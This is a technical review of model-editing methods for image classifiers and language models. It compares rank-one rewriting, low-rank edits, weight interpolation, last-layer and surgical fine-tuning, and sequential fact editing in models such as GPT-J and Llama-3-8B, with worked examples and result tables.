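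Real layers are closer to the second situation. VGG16's last convolutional layers have a 14 × 14 grid, so one altered picture supplies at most 196 keys, each with 512 entries. These keys can change V in at most 196 directions, and V keeps its random starting values in the remaining 316 or more. More exemplars let V change in more directions, but features from a handful of road scenes will still be a poor sample of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

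This also suggests where a limit on rank could help. With many keys to match, single-layer fine-tuning can make a separate adjustment for each one and fit details found only in that photograph. A rank-one update has to correct every snowy location with the same response. If the locations share a pattern that represents snow, the limit pushes the edit towards that pattern. This argument depends on features lining up with recognisable patterns, which is part of the associative-memory view, but not on a least-squares memory or C.

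### LoRA, MEND and rank-one memories

Direct editing uses the same parametrisation as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method for fine-tuning large models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains an update BA of rank r, which has r(d_in + d_out) parameters for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. It usually learns a whole task from labelled data, whereas a direct edit matches the features of a few image pairs in one layer. MEND, the editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, instead uses a low-rank decomposition of the fine-tuning gradient. *Little by Little* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interprets LoRA as an associative memory like Kohonen's, with each row of A as a key and the matching column of B as its value, so that a rank-r update stores r pairs. An ordinary low-rank update responds to every input that overlaps with one of its keys. The paper's method, MoRAM, scores all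 the stored keys against each token and uses only the best matches, which limits leakage without using C. In experiments on CLIP and language models, this selection did as well as or better than a separately trained selector, so keys learned purely by gradient descent can evidently carry useful information about when an update should apply.

### How edited networks cope with changed images

The direct edit was part of a wider study of robustness. Tests of locality normally use images similar to the training data, but a deployed classifier also receives images that differ systematically from that data, for instance because of noise or blur. This difference is called distribution shift. An edit could preserve accuracy on ordinary images and still reduce it on shifted ones.

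Brown and colleagues examined a VGG16 and a Vision Transformer, both trained on ImageNet, and ViT-L/14, a large Vision Transformer version of CLIP. Their tasks included the snow photographs and synthetic concept changes from 2021 and, for CLIP, the image datasets MNIST, SVHN and KITTI. They compared rewriting and direct low-rank edits with several kinds of fine-tuning.

They measured two penalties: how an edit changes the network's performance on ordinary categories under distribution shift, and how well the corrected behaviour survives when images from the edited task are corrupted. An edit that teaches a network to recognise buses in snow could score well on the first and badly on the second if the network still recognises most blurred photographs but fails to recognise a blurred bus in snow.

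The penalties are negative numbers, so a value further below zero means a greater loss. The method with the "highest" plotted penalty did the least harm, which makes verbal rankings of the methods easy to read in the wrong order.

Edits tended to reduce general robustness, by an amount that depended on the method. *Robustness of edited neural networks*, the version of the work presented at an ICLR workshop in 2023, concludes that "more constrained techniques that modify less of the model" best preserve robustness. This is consistent with the case for low-rank edits but not specific to them, since training one layer instead of many also modifies less of the model without limiting the rank of the change.

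In its comparison of more and less constrained methods, the study uses "global" for two kinds of training that change different parts of the network. Supervised global fine-tuning fine-tunes the later layers, using a loss on the final prediction. Global feature matching computes its loss at the output of the chosen layer. Later layers don't affect that loss, so the method trains the chosen layer and the earlier ones.

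If the chosen layer is the last convolution in VGG16, the supervised variant trains about 126 million weights, in that layer and the three fully connected layers after it. Feature matching trains about 15 million, in the 13 convolutional layers. It can also change the keys by altering how the network turns pixels into features, whereas the supervised variant leaves the keys unchanged and alters how the network processes them. A difference in their results therefore cannot be attributed to the presence or absence of labels.

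When Brown and colleagues corrupted the images of the edited task, direct low-rank edits were less robust than the alternatives. Both versions of the paper report this result, which is the study's clearest evidence against the idea that low rank alone explains the results. Rewriting is also low-rank, so the weakness must come from another difference between the two methods.

The direction of the update is an obvious candidate explanation. Corruption moves the key at a snowy patch from k* to k* + n, which changes the edit's response from Vᵀk* to Vᵀk* + Vᵀn. If V still contains a large random remainder from its starting value, Vᵀn may be large, making the correction too strong or too weak. But the theory does not clearly favour rewriting, because C⁻¹ gives most weight to directions that ordinary inputs seldom use, and corruption may push a key in those directions. Whether C makes an edit more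 or less stable under noise would need to be tested by experiment. The 1 × 1 form of the direct edit could also have contributed.

### From "much" to "some"

The first version of the paper, from 28 February 2023, answers the original question by stating that "much of the effectiveness is due to rank restriction alone". The revised version, from 17 July, weakens this claim by replacing "much" with "some". The February abstract presented direct low-rank editing and an interpolation method as two new algorithms, but the July abstract presented only the interpolation method.

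The evidence better supports "some." Apportioning the credit would require comparing three edits of the layer, each differing from the previous one in one respect: an unrestricted edit, a low-rank edit that does not use C, and a low-rank edit whose direction comes from C. The gain from the first to the second would measure the effect of rank, and the gain from the second to the third would measure the effect of C. Direct editing only approximates the second edit. It learns its direction rather than using a fixed one, it can learn a substitute for C from the rest of each exemplar, and on VGG16 it lacks the 3 × 3 reach of rewriting. Some of these differences improve its results and others worsen them.

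Brown and colleagues report a mean-centring error in their code for the rewriting baseline. Centring subtracts the average from a set of vectors, and it can change a rewriting edit considerably. When a function has replaced all negative feature values with zero, the features' average is far from zero. Centring the ordinary keys turns C into their covariance matrix, which no longer reflects how heavily inputs use the average direction, so an edit can then disturb that direction without apparent penalty.

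Centring the chosen keys, which means subtracting their average from each, would be worse. In the earlier example, a wheel covering two locations had the keys (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), whose strongest common direction is (8, 1, 1). Subtracting their average, (4, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and the strongest direction becomes (0, 1, −1). This removes the feature that both locations share and leaves only the difference between them. An error of this kind can make rewriting look weaker than it is and the direct edit look like a closer match. The paper also acknowledges leakage between training and test data, which tends to inflate the results of methods that fit their examples closely.

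The study's most serious limitation is that Brown and colleagues did not repeat the test on categories that supplied no exemplars, where Santurkar and colleagues had found rewriting clearly better than fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues drew their synthetic exemplars from many categories, so an edit could succeed without generalizing to categories outside the exemplars.

The finding that low rank accounts for part of rewriting's success therefore applies to the easier half of the problem. A direct edit may generalize across categories just as well, since the unrestricted edits of 2021 generalized poorly, which suggests that the restriction itself helped. But a direction learned from three or ten pictures of one category may contain much that is specific to that category, and neither the loss nor a statistic such as C would remove it.

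### Interpolating between old and new weights

The other method in the study uses neither low rank nor C. It fine-tunes a single layer in the ordinary way, from W to W′, and then mixes the two sets of weights:

W_α = (1 − α)W + αW′.

The network is unedited at α = 0 and has the full effect of fine-tuning at α = 1. Brown and colleagues call this 1-layer interpolation, or 1-LI. The user adjusts α to trade accuracy on the edited task against general robustness, and can try many values without training again.

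For a linear layer, the change in every output is α times the full change. The damage is a squared distance, so it is α² times the full damage, or a quarter of it when α is one half. A classifier often needs only part of the correction, because its prediction flips as soon as one category's score overtakes another's. Some range of α can therefore give most of the benefit with little of the harm.

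Interpolation makes an edit smaller but cannot improve its direction. In the two-dimensional example, the plain update causes damage of 10. Scaling it back to α = 0.6 reduces the damage to 3.6, the same as rewriting, but the output for k* then reaches only (1, 2.2) instead of (1, 3). MEMIT's shorter step for a single fact combines the two methods, since it is exactly an interpolation between the original weights and the rewriting edit.

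The interpolation step comes from PAINT, a method that Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues developed for CLIP in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022). PAINT fine-tunes the network on a task where it does badly, then interpolates all the trained weights rather than those of one layer. Fine-tuning leaves CLIP's final classification layer unchanged. That layer comes from the written category names, so the patched network can still sort pictures into new categories. PAINT chooses α using held-out images from the new task and from a task where the old network was already good.

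PAINT raised the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks while lowering its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The nine include the three tasks that Brown and colleagues used for CLIP: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed in the street) and KITTI (judging the distance to a vehicle in driving scenes). These tasks are much broader than the repair of a single rule. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned for 2,000 steps with 128 labelled images in each step, while a 2021-style edit starts from one to ten exemplars.

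Ilharco and colleagues also compared interpolation with simpler ways of limiting the damage. Stopping the training early, penalising movement away from the original weights and changing the learning rate all involved a trade-off between accuracy on new tasks and accuracy on old ones. Interpolation reached the same trade-offs after only one training run. Results improved with the size of the network, and the weights and features of larger networks changed less during fine-tuning. Convolutional ResNets were harder to patch than Vision Transformers of similar size, so the results on CLIP may overstate how well interpolation would work on VGG16.

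Patching sometimes improved accuracy on categories outside the training data. When the researchers split EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, into halves with no shared categories, patching on one half raised accuracy on the other by 7.3 points. Training on synthetic typographic attacks raised accuracy on real ones by 41 points, whereas the 2021 edit of CLIP had neutralised only the word "iPod". Both gains came from training that could change every layer, with no limit on rank, so an edit does not need to be low-rank to generalize when labelled data are plentiful.

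Interpolation made a large difference when Ilharco and colleagues patched a smaller CLIP network, ViT-B/32, on the nine tasks one after another. Combined accuracy, which gives the new tasks and the old one equal weight, rose 11 points when they interpolated after each task. Without interpolation, it fell 4.6 points because each round of fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned before.

1-LI applies the same idea to a much smaller part of the network. Brown and colleagues tested it on MNIST, SVHN and KITTI, and the workshop version reports strong generalization for both 1-LI and direct low-rank edits. A single layer of ViT-L/14 is a small fraction of the network, but fine-tuning can still change it at full rank, so the 1-LI result fits an explanation by rank less well than it fits the study's broader finding about modifying less of the model. Choosing α requires images of the new task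 to measure what the edit gains, and ordinary images, preferably with shifted ones as well, to measure what it loses. Rewriting also needs ordinary images, but only to compute C, and they do not need labels.

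## Supervised fine-tuning of later layers as the rival method (2021 to 2026)

Most people whose classifier fails in snow would first label some snowy photographs and try ordinary fine-tuning. In the 2021 tests, fine-tuning usually caused more errors in other categories than it corrected. It has done much better elsewhere, with both language models and image classifiers, so the 2021 failure needs an explanation.

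### Four differences at once

Rewriting targets an internal pattern, while later-layer fine-tuning targets a class label. The methods also differ in how many layers they change and how tightly they constrain the update. Rewriting uses C to protect old behaviour, but fine-tuning has no such protection unless the user adds ordinary images to the training set.

Most published comparisons change several of these at once:

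| Comparison | Target | Number of layers | Freedom of the update | Use of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and later-layer fine-tuning (Santurkar and colleagues) | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| Rewriting and single-layer fine-tuning (Santurkar and colleagues) | differs | same | differs | differs |
| Rewriting and unrestricted feature matching (Santurkar and colleagues) | same | same | differs | differs |
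| Rewriting and direct low-rank edits (Brown and colleagues) | same | same | differs slightly | differs |
| ROME and constrained fine-tuning (Meng and colleagues) | differs in part | same | differs | differs |

Single-layer fine-tuning also failed in other categories in 2021, so the number of layers is unlikely to be the main cause. Santurkar and colleagues also used different training schedules, running rewriting for 10,000 to 80,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and fine-tuning for 500 to 800 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent. But they checked that the best fine-tuning settings lay inside the range they searched, so longer training would probably not have prevented the failure. The training target is a more promising explanation, because training on a single category's label has a predictable side effect.

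### How training on one category harms the others

The output layer of a classifier gives each category c a score z_c = w_cᵀh, where h is the feature vector that enters the layer and w_c is the category's row of weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_c. Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the labelled category. One step of gradient descent with step size η then makes two changes:

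```
labelled category y:     w_y  becomes  w_y + η(1 − p_y)h
every other category c:  w_c  becomes  w_c − ηp_c h
```

For a second image that is not in the training set and has features h′, the score for category y changes by η(1 − p_y)(hᵀh′).

Suppose the training image is a police van in snow with features (1, 2), the classifier gives "police van" a probability of 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The second image is a fire truck with features (2, 1). Its score for "police van" rises by

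0.1 × (1 − 0.2) × (1×2 + 2×1) = 0.32,

although the classifier never saw it during training. The training image's own score rises by 0.40, only a little more. If the classifier had also given the van a 0.5 probability of being a fire truck, the second image's score for "fire truck" falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.20. The correct answer has then lost 0.52 relative to the wrong one in a single step. A bias term, if the layer has one, adds another 0.08 to the "police van" score of every image.

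In VGG16 and the ResNets, the features that enter the output layer are never negative, so hᵀh′ can't be negative either. Training on a van therefore raises the "police van" score of every picture that shares an active feature with it.

Restricting the update to low rank does not prevent this bias, because the change from one image already has rank one. The bias comes from the update's column vector, which favours one category over the others. In single-layer fine-tuning of a convolutional layer, the output rows stay fixed, but the gradient still changes the layer's features to raise the "police van" score, whereas feature matching has no term that favours a category.

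This bias probably explains why CLIP mistook the vase for a teapot after later-layer fine-tuning. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that some of the corrections also happened because the fine-tuning had changed how readily the network predicted each category.

More varied data counteracts the bias with a correction that exemplars from one category can't supply. Suppose the training set also includes the fire truck, correctly labeled, and the classifier gives it probability q of being a police van. In the same step, this example changes the fire truck's own "police van" score by −0.1 × q × 5, or −0.5q. When q is 0.1, that removes only 0.05 of the unwanted 0.32 increase. The correction grows with q, and at q = 0.64 it cancels the increase completely.

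### Retraining only the last layer

Fine-tuning requires less from the user than rewriting. It needs labelled photographs, but no altered copies and no mask around the concept. A user who does not know that snow is causing the errors can still collect and label pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

The best evidence that this can work comes from research on spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are otherwise unrelated to it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the classifier must separate waterbirds from landbirds. The background usually matches the bird. The two matching combinations have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the two mismatched ones have 184 and 56.

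An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these pictures averaged 98.1% accuracy, but reached only 74.9% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. In a version of the experiment with no mismatched training images, accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

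Kirichenko and colleagues therefore froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a new one trained on held-out images in which all four combinations were equally common. They trained this layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. They also penalized large weights to reduce the layer's reliance on irrelevant features, and the strength of this penalty was the only setting they had to tune.

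| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, and it requires group labels for every training example. Retraining the last layer required them only for the smaller held-out set, but it lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3% on CelebA.

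This is strong evidence that supervised training of a late layer can remove a bad rule, but it doesn't count against low-rank edits. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the last layer's two rows of weights, which is a single vector, so any retraining of that layer on Waterbirds or CelebA amounts to a rank-one change.

Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already computes. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier to make it rely less on texture, using a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had removed the original textures. On images where shape and texture pointed to different categories, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4 to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy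 on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0 to 65.1%, or to 74.5% when the training set included ordinary pictures as well.

Later work has narrowed the claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could help the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still described the method as the leading approach to this problem.

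In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining on held-out data had sometimes helped even when that data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that a network's features collapse onto the average of each category during training and that held-out images avoid this. They then varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining generally beat ordinary training on all the data only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels had improved the balance indirectly, such as by giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong.

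The benefit therefore comes mainly from the data rather than the choice of layer. The 2021 result used one to ten exemplars from a single category, which is about as unbalanced as a training set can be, so supervised fine-tuning should do worst under that condition. But balancing the groups also requires knowing which clue is misleading, or having a good proxy for it, and finding examples that go against the clue, such as images of cows on beaches.

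### Which layers to train

Later-layer fine-tuning always includes the output layer, where the bias towards the training category enters most directly. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) dropped the convention of tuning only the later layers. They trained one block of layers at a time, with the rest frozen, and compared each result with fine-tuning the whole network. For image corruptions, they typically trained on about 1,000 labelled pictures, compared with 50,000 for the original network.

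| Change in the data | Best block | Before | All layers | Best block only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | first | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | first | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| New kinds of object within each category (Entity-30) | middle | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Swapped labels (CIFAR-Flip) | last | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, training the last layer worked best, as Kirichenko and colleagues had found. For a CLIP Vision Transformer, the best layers to train also depended on the kind of change. On tissue images from different hospitals, where the lighting varies, training only the embedding layer at the start of the network gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for training the whole network. On satellite images of buildings from different regions, training the last three attention blocks did best, with 44.9% compared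 with 38.9% for the whole network.

A two-layer network that computes vᵀσ(Bx), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why. If every input changes from x to Ax and A is invertible, replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Training v alone may not be enough, because the old B may have discarded information that the altered inputs carry. If instead the inputs stay the same but every correct output changes sign, replacing v with −v solves the problem. Training B alone may fail, because if all the entries of v are positive, no choice of B can make the output negative.

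Lee and colleagues also damaged a trained network by adding noise to its first block. Training only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for training all layers and 33.7% for training only the last layer. With little data, training the undamaged layers lowers accuracy because their weights drift away from values that were already good. The advantage of training only the first block over training all layers shrank as the number of training images grew.

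Snow on a road changes local texture, so these results might suggest training an early block, whereas rewriting had worked best in deep layers. The difference in data may explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues trained on pictures from every category, with one picture per category even in their smallest sets. They also measured accuracy only on the new kind of data, so their results provide little evidence about locality.

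Choosing which block to fine-tune takes one training run per block, plus held-out images to compare the results. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving each group of weights a learning rate in proportion to its relative gradient, the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights. This matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven tasks but usually did worse than fine-tuning the best single block.

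An earlier version of *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reported that a gradient-based diagnostic could pick the layers to repair in an image classifier. The revised version tests all 35 ways of choosing three of the network's seven layer groups. The group with the largest gradients was a good choice but not the best, while retraining the groups with the smallest gradients added 13 to 20 errors to the original 453. The paper concludes that any claim about layer selection needs a comparison with the other possible selections.

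How much of the network has to change also depends on the task. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) concerns networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Training only the output head and the normalisation layers, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a network from random weights. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a language model had to learn specialist knowledge. Single-layer fine-tuning, using the best combination of the six layers and three learning rates tried, improved on the model before fine-tuning in all three test collections, but ordinary fine-tuning did better in each.

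### Fine-tuning as an editor of facts

Since ROME, papers on editing language models had used fine-tuning as a weak baseline. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors on large batches of facts after two small changes, one of which was to compute the loss only on the new answer and not on the prompt.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, examined the code behind earlier comparisons and blamed the training procedure. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole training set many times, in small batches. In the versions used as editing baselines, the model trained on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training, and the ordinary procedure breadth-first.

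They compared the two using FT-M, which trains the feed-forward part of a chosen layer on the whole answer, and kept everything else the same, including a batch size of one. On zsRE facts, breadth-first training raised FT-M's success rate in three small models from 2023 and 2024: from 75.3 to 99.7% in Llama-3-8B, from 41.1 to 100% in Mistral-7B, and from 58.7 to 99.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

To test whether earlier edits survived later ones, the researchers split 1,000 facts into five groups. After depth-first training on each group in turn, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. Breadth-first training left all five groups between 97 and 99%. The gradient example explains the difference well. Each new edit shifts the scores of earlier edits that share features with it, and depth-first training never returns to correct them.

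FT-L, a version of the constrained fine-tuning in the ROME experiments, scored about zero under both training orders. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which covers only the last token of the answer. Training on one fact at a time also damaged the models' general abilities, and larger batches reduced this damage.

Yang and colleagues then searched for the best place to train. In Llama-3-8B they tested 160 places, five parts in each of 32 layers. Training almost any one of them inserted the facts, but the effects on paraphrases and general ability varied. Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains one place per model, such as the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22 in Llama-3-8B.

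The main test inserted 3,000 facts from each of three collections into each of the three models. It compared LocFT-BF with six other editors: MEMIT, two related methods (RECT and AlphaEdit, which uses null-space projection), two methods that compute updates from gradients or feature statistics (RLEdit and UltraEdit), and one that adds a separate memory (WISE). LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of collection and model, beating the second-best method by an average of 33.7 percentage points. Some results for Llama-3-8B are below. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, and the unedited model scored 57.3.

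| 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B | zsRE success | Paraphrases | General ability | CounterFact success | Paraphrases | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 98.5 | 87.6 | 40.4 | 99.6 | 95.1 | 31.5 |

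LocFT-BF scored poorly on CounterFact paraphrases because those prompts put irrelevant text in front of the question. MEMIT and AlphaEdit account for this by placing random prefixes before each fact. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF the same kind of prefixes, its score rose from 33.2% to 50.9%, higher than either method's. Some of the older methods' ability to generalize therefore came from their training text rather than the algebra of their weight updates.

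In the last row, which comes from a different software library, fine-tuning every layer generalized best but severely damaged Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It did little or no damage to Qwen2.5-7B, so the damage can depend on the model as well as the number of layers.

In the largest test, Yang and colleagues inserted 100,000 zsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B. The success rate was 99.8% on the edited facts and 57.6% on paraphrases, while the general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. In slides for ICLR 2026, where the paper appeared, Yang (2026) argued that the wrong pipeline had led to the wrong conclusion.

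The comparison has its own imbalances. LocFT-BF trains on all the facts in every pass, while a sequential editor handles each batch once. To add facts later, a LocFT-BF user has to keep all the earlier ones and train on the growing collection. Yang and colleagues tried 160 places to apply their own method but, apart from batch size, used the published settings for the rival methods. They also replaced the usual test of locality with general benchmarks, which can miss damage to individual facts.

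### What happened to unrelated facts

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured that damage in *KLOD*. They inserted 3,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B with LocFT-BF and checked how often the model's answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. LocFT-BF scored 1.9% on CounterFact and 51.2% on zsRE. The specialised editors also did badly on CounterFact, where AlphaEdit scored 15.8% and ROME scored 1.0%.

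Jeong and colleagues also found that general ability fell sharply, from 62.1 to 41.9, whereas Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss. Both teams trained the same matrix of the same model on 3,000 CounterFact facts and averaged scores on the same five benchmarks. Details of the implementation or evaluation evidently matter a great deal, and the claim that LocFT-BF preserves general ability is less secure than it appeared from the 2025 results.

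*KLOD* gives an explanation similar to the gradient example. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model raises the new answer's score or lowers all the others, however probable the new answer already is. Jeong and colleagues changed the loss so that it stops raising the new answer's probability at 0.85, and so that it penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other possible answers and any change in the predictions within the prompt. For example, if the model gave Paris 0.6, Lyon 0.3 and Rome 0.1 before an edit to Rome, the ideal result is 0.85 for Rome, with Paris still twice as likely as Lyon.

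The new loss raised locality on CounterFact from 1.9 to 44.8% and restored general ability to 60.8, while edit success stayed at 99.7%. Success on paraphrases fell from 55.8 to 47.4%. The probability limit alone raised locality only to 2.0%, so nearly all the gain came from the two penalties. Their role in fine-tuning is roughly that of C in rewriting, but they protect the model's predictions on the edited prompts, while C protects one layer's responses to ordinary inputs. After 150,000 zsRE edits, locality was still around 60%, compared with roughly 30% for LocFT-BF.

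Other studies support parts of the reassessment. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested edits written as free text instead of subject–relation–object triples. Its version of fine-tuning stayed accurate in batches of up to 100 and outperformed other editors by a wider margin as batch size grew. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses low-rank fine-tuning on demonstrations to make narrow changes to frontier language models, without first locating the weights responsible. It also warns that a small change can vanish when a developer rounds the weights for release, which would also apply to a rank-one edit.

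Some papers still use the old fine-tuning baseline. *MuEdit* (2026) trains for 30 epochs on each edit, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* trains and merges a new rank-eight update for every fact, then reports that fine-tuning degrades rapidly. Such results are evidence against depth-first training, not against fine-tuning in general.

Models fine-tuned on new facts, like those given rank-one edits, also often fail to use those facts as steps in reasoning. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model has to get from "Rome" to "Italy" to answer which country the tower's city is in. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuned models answered only about 30% of such questions correctly, because training had taught them to give the new answer without changing the internal representation that the second step uses. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model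 Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports 16.1% accuracy on two-step questions for rank-one edits of a single layer and 31.6% when the same fact was written into six layers. The two papers used different sets of questions, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair comparison would give both methods the same examples, so fine-tuning should get the original image of each pair as well as the altered one. It should also be allowed to train on the ordinary images that rewriting uses to compute C. Fine-tuning needs labels for those images, but the original network's predictions could serve where no others exist.

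Both methods also need the same validation data, a similar number of trial settings, and a layer search. The fine-tuning search should include training early blocks with the later layers frozen, as well as the usual training of all layers from a chosen one to the output. Santurkar and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions, although they tried slightly fewer settings for fine-tuning than for rewriting. The 2025 tests on language models did not meet them, because only the new method had a broad layer search.

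Training on examples from one category biases the model, and measuring that bias requires testing on categories that supplied no examples. Brown and colleagues did not run this test. For language models, neighbourhood prompts provide this check, and general benchmarks cannot replace them.

Even a test that met all these conditions would compare two methods that differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of the training target, one could keep the rewriting update W + Λ(C⁻¹u)ᵀ and learn Λ from class labels instead of from the features of the original image. Both versions would then use the same layer, rank and C, so any remaining gap in other categories would come from the labels.

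## Layer choice, repeated edits and lasting damage in language models (2023 to 2026)

ROME edits a middle layer because the feed-forward effects measured by causal tracing, averaged over many facts, were strongest there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for an individual fact.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

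The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers and recorded what share of the lost probability returned. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit as

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the new object. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

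At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and tracing results was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked by replacing a stored fact, they should succeed most where tracing finds the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

This score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results at the last layer. However, the researchers found the same pattern with paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL and with fine-tuning as the editor. They also tried related tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

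Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough vector from one edited layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute about the old object. On this account, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. The researchers admit that this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the place where information enters should matter.

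Tracing may still help find a general region to edit. It drew attention to the subject's last token and to the early and middle feed-forward layers, where edits work well on average. Hase and colleagues accept this. But an editor can also find a good default layer by testing a few dozen edits at each layer, and tracing results don't justify choosing a different layer for a particular fact.

### Why repeated edits add up

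An edit that overrides a fact adds to the weights without removing what was already there. The rewriting formula limits the side effects of each edit separately, so the total effect of a thousand edits can still be large.

One problem is that the editor computes C once, from ordinary text, before the first edit. The keys of edited facts have no special weight in it, so a later edit can disturb an earlier one at almost no cost to the objective. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit produced a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 2.8), which returns (1, 3) for the key (1, 1). Suppose a second edit must add 1 to the first entry of the output for (0, 1). The direction C⁻¹k* is then (0, 1), and the update is

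```
| 0  1 |
| 0  0 |
```

The first edited key now returns (2, 3) instead of (1, 3). Changing the top row of the update to (−1, 1) would preserve the first edit, but it would lower the first entry of the output for the ordinary key (3, 0) by 3. In two dimensions, no update can make the new edit and leave the outputs for both of these keys unchanged.

Each edit also starts from the current weights, so the damage from earlier edits becomes part of the behaviour that the next edit is meant to preserve, and nothing moves the layer back toward its original weights. MEMIT has a further problem because it edits several layers. Changes in the earlier layers alter the keys that reach the later ones, so the stored C for the later layers gradually goes out of date.

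Finally, the total change to the weights grows. Its squared size after many edits is

‖Σ Δₜ‖² = Σ ‖Δₜ‖² + 2 Σ ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of edits, and for rank-one updates ⟨Δₛ, Δₜ⟩ = (ΛₛᵀΛₜ)(dₛᵀdₜ). A thousand updates of size one add up to a change of about 32 if none of them overlap, but to 1,000 if they all point the same way.

### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied CounterFact edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, in four random sequences of 1,000. At first ROME inserted almost every fact, but neighbourhood scores fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. The model then broke down abruptly, after as few as 100 edits in some sequences and as many as 1,000 in others. It lost nearly all its edits, could no longer be edited successfully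 and failed at four ordinary language tasks. MEMIT lasted about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and lost roughly a third as many facts as ROME.

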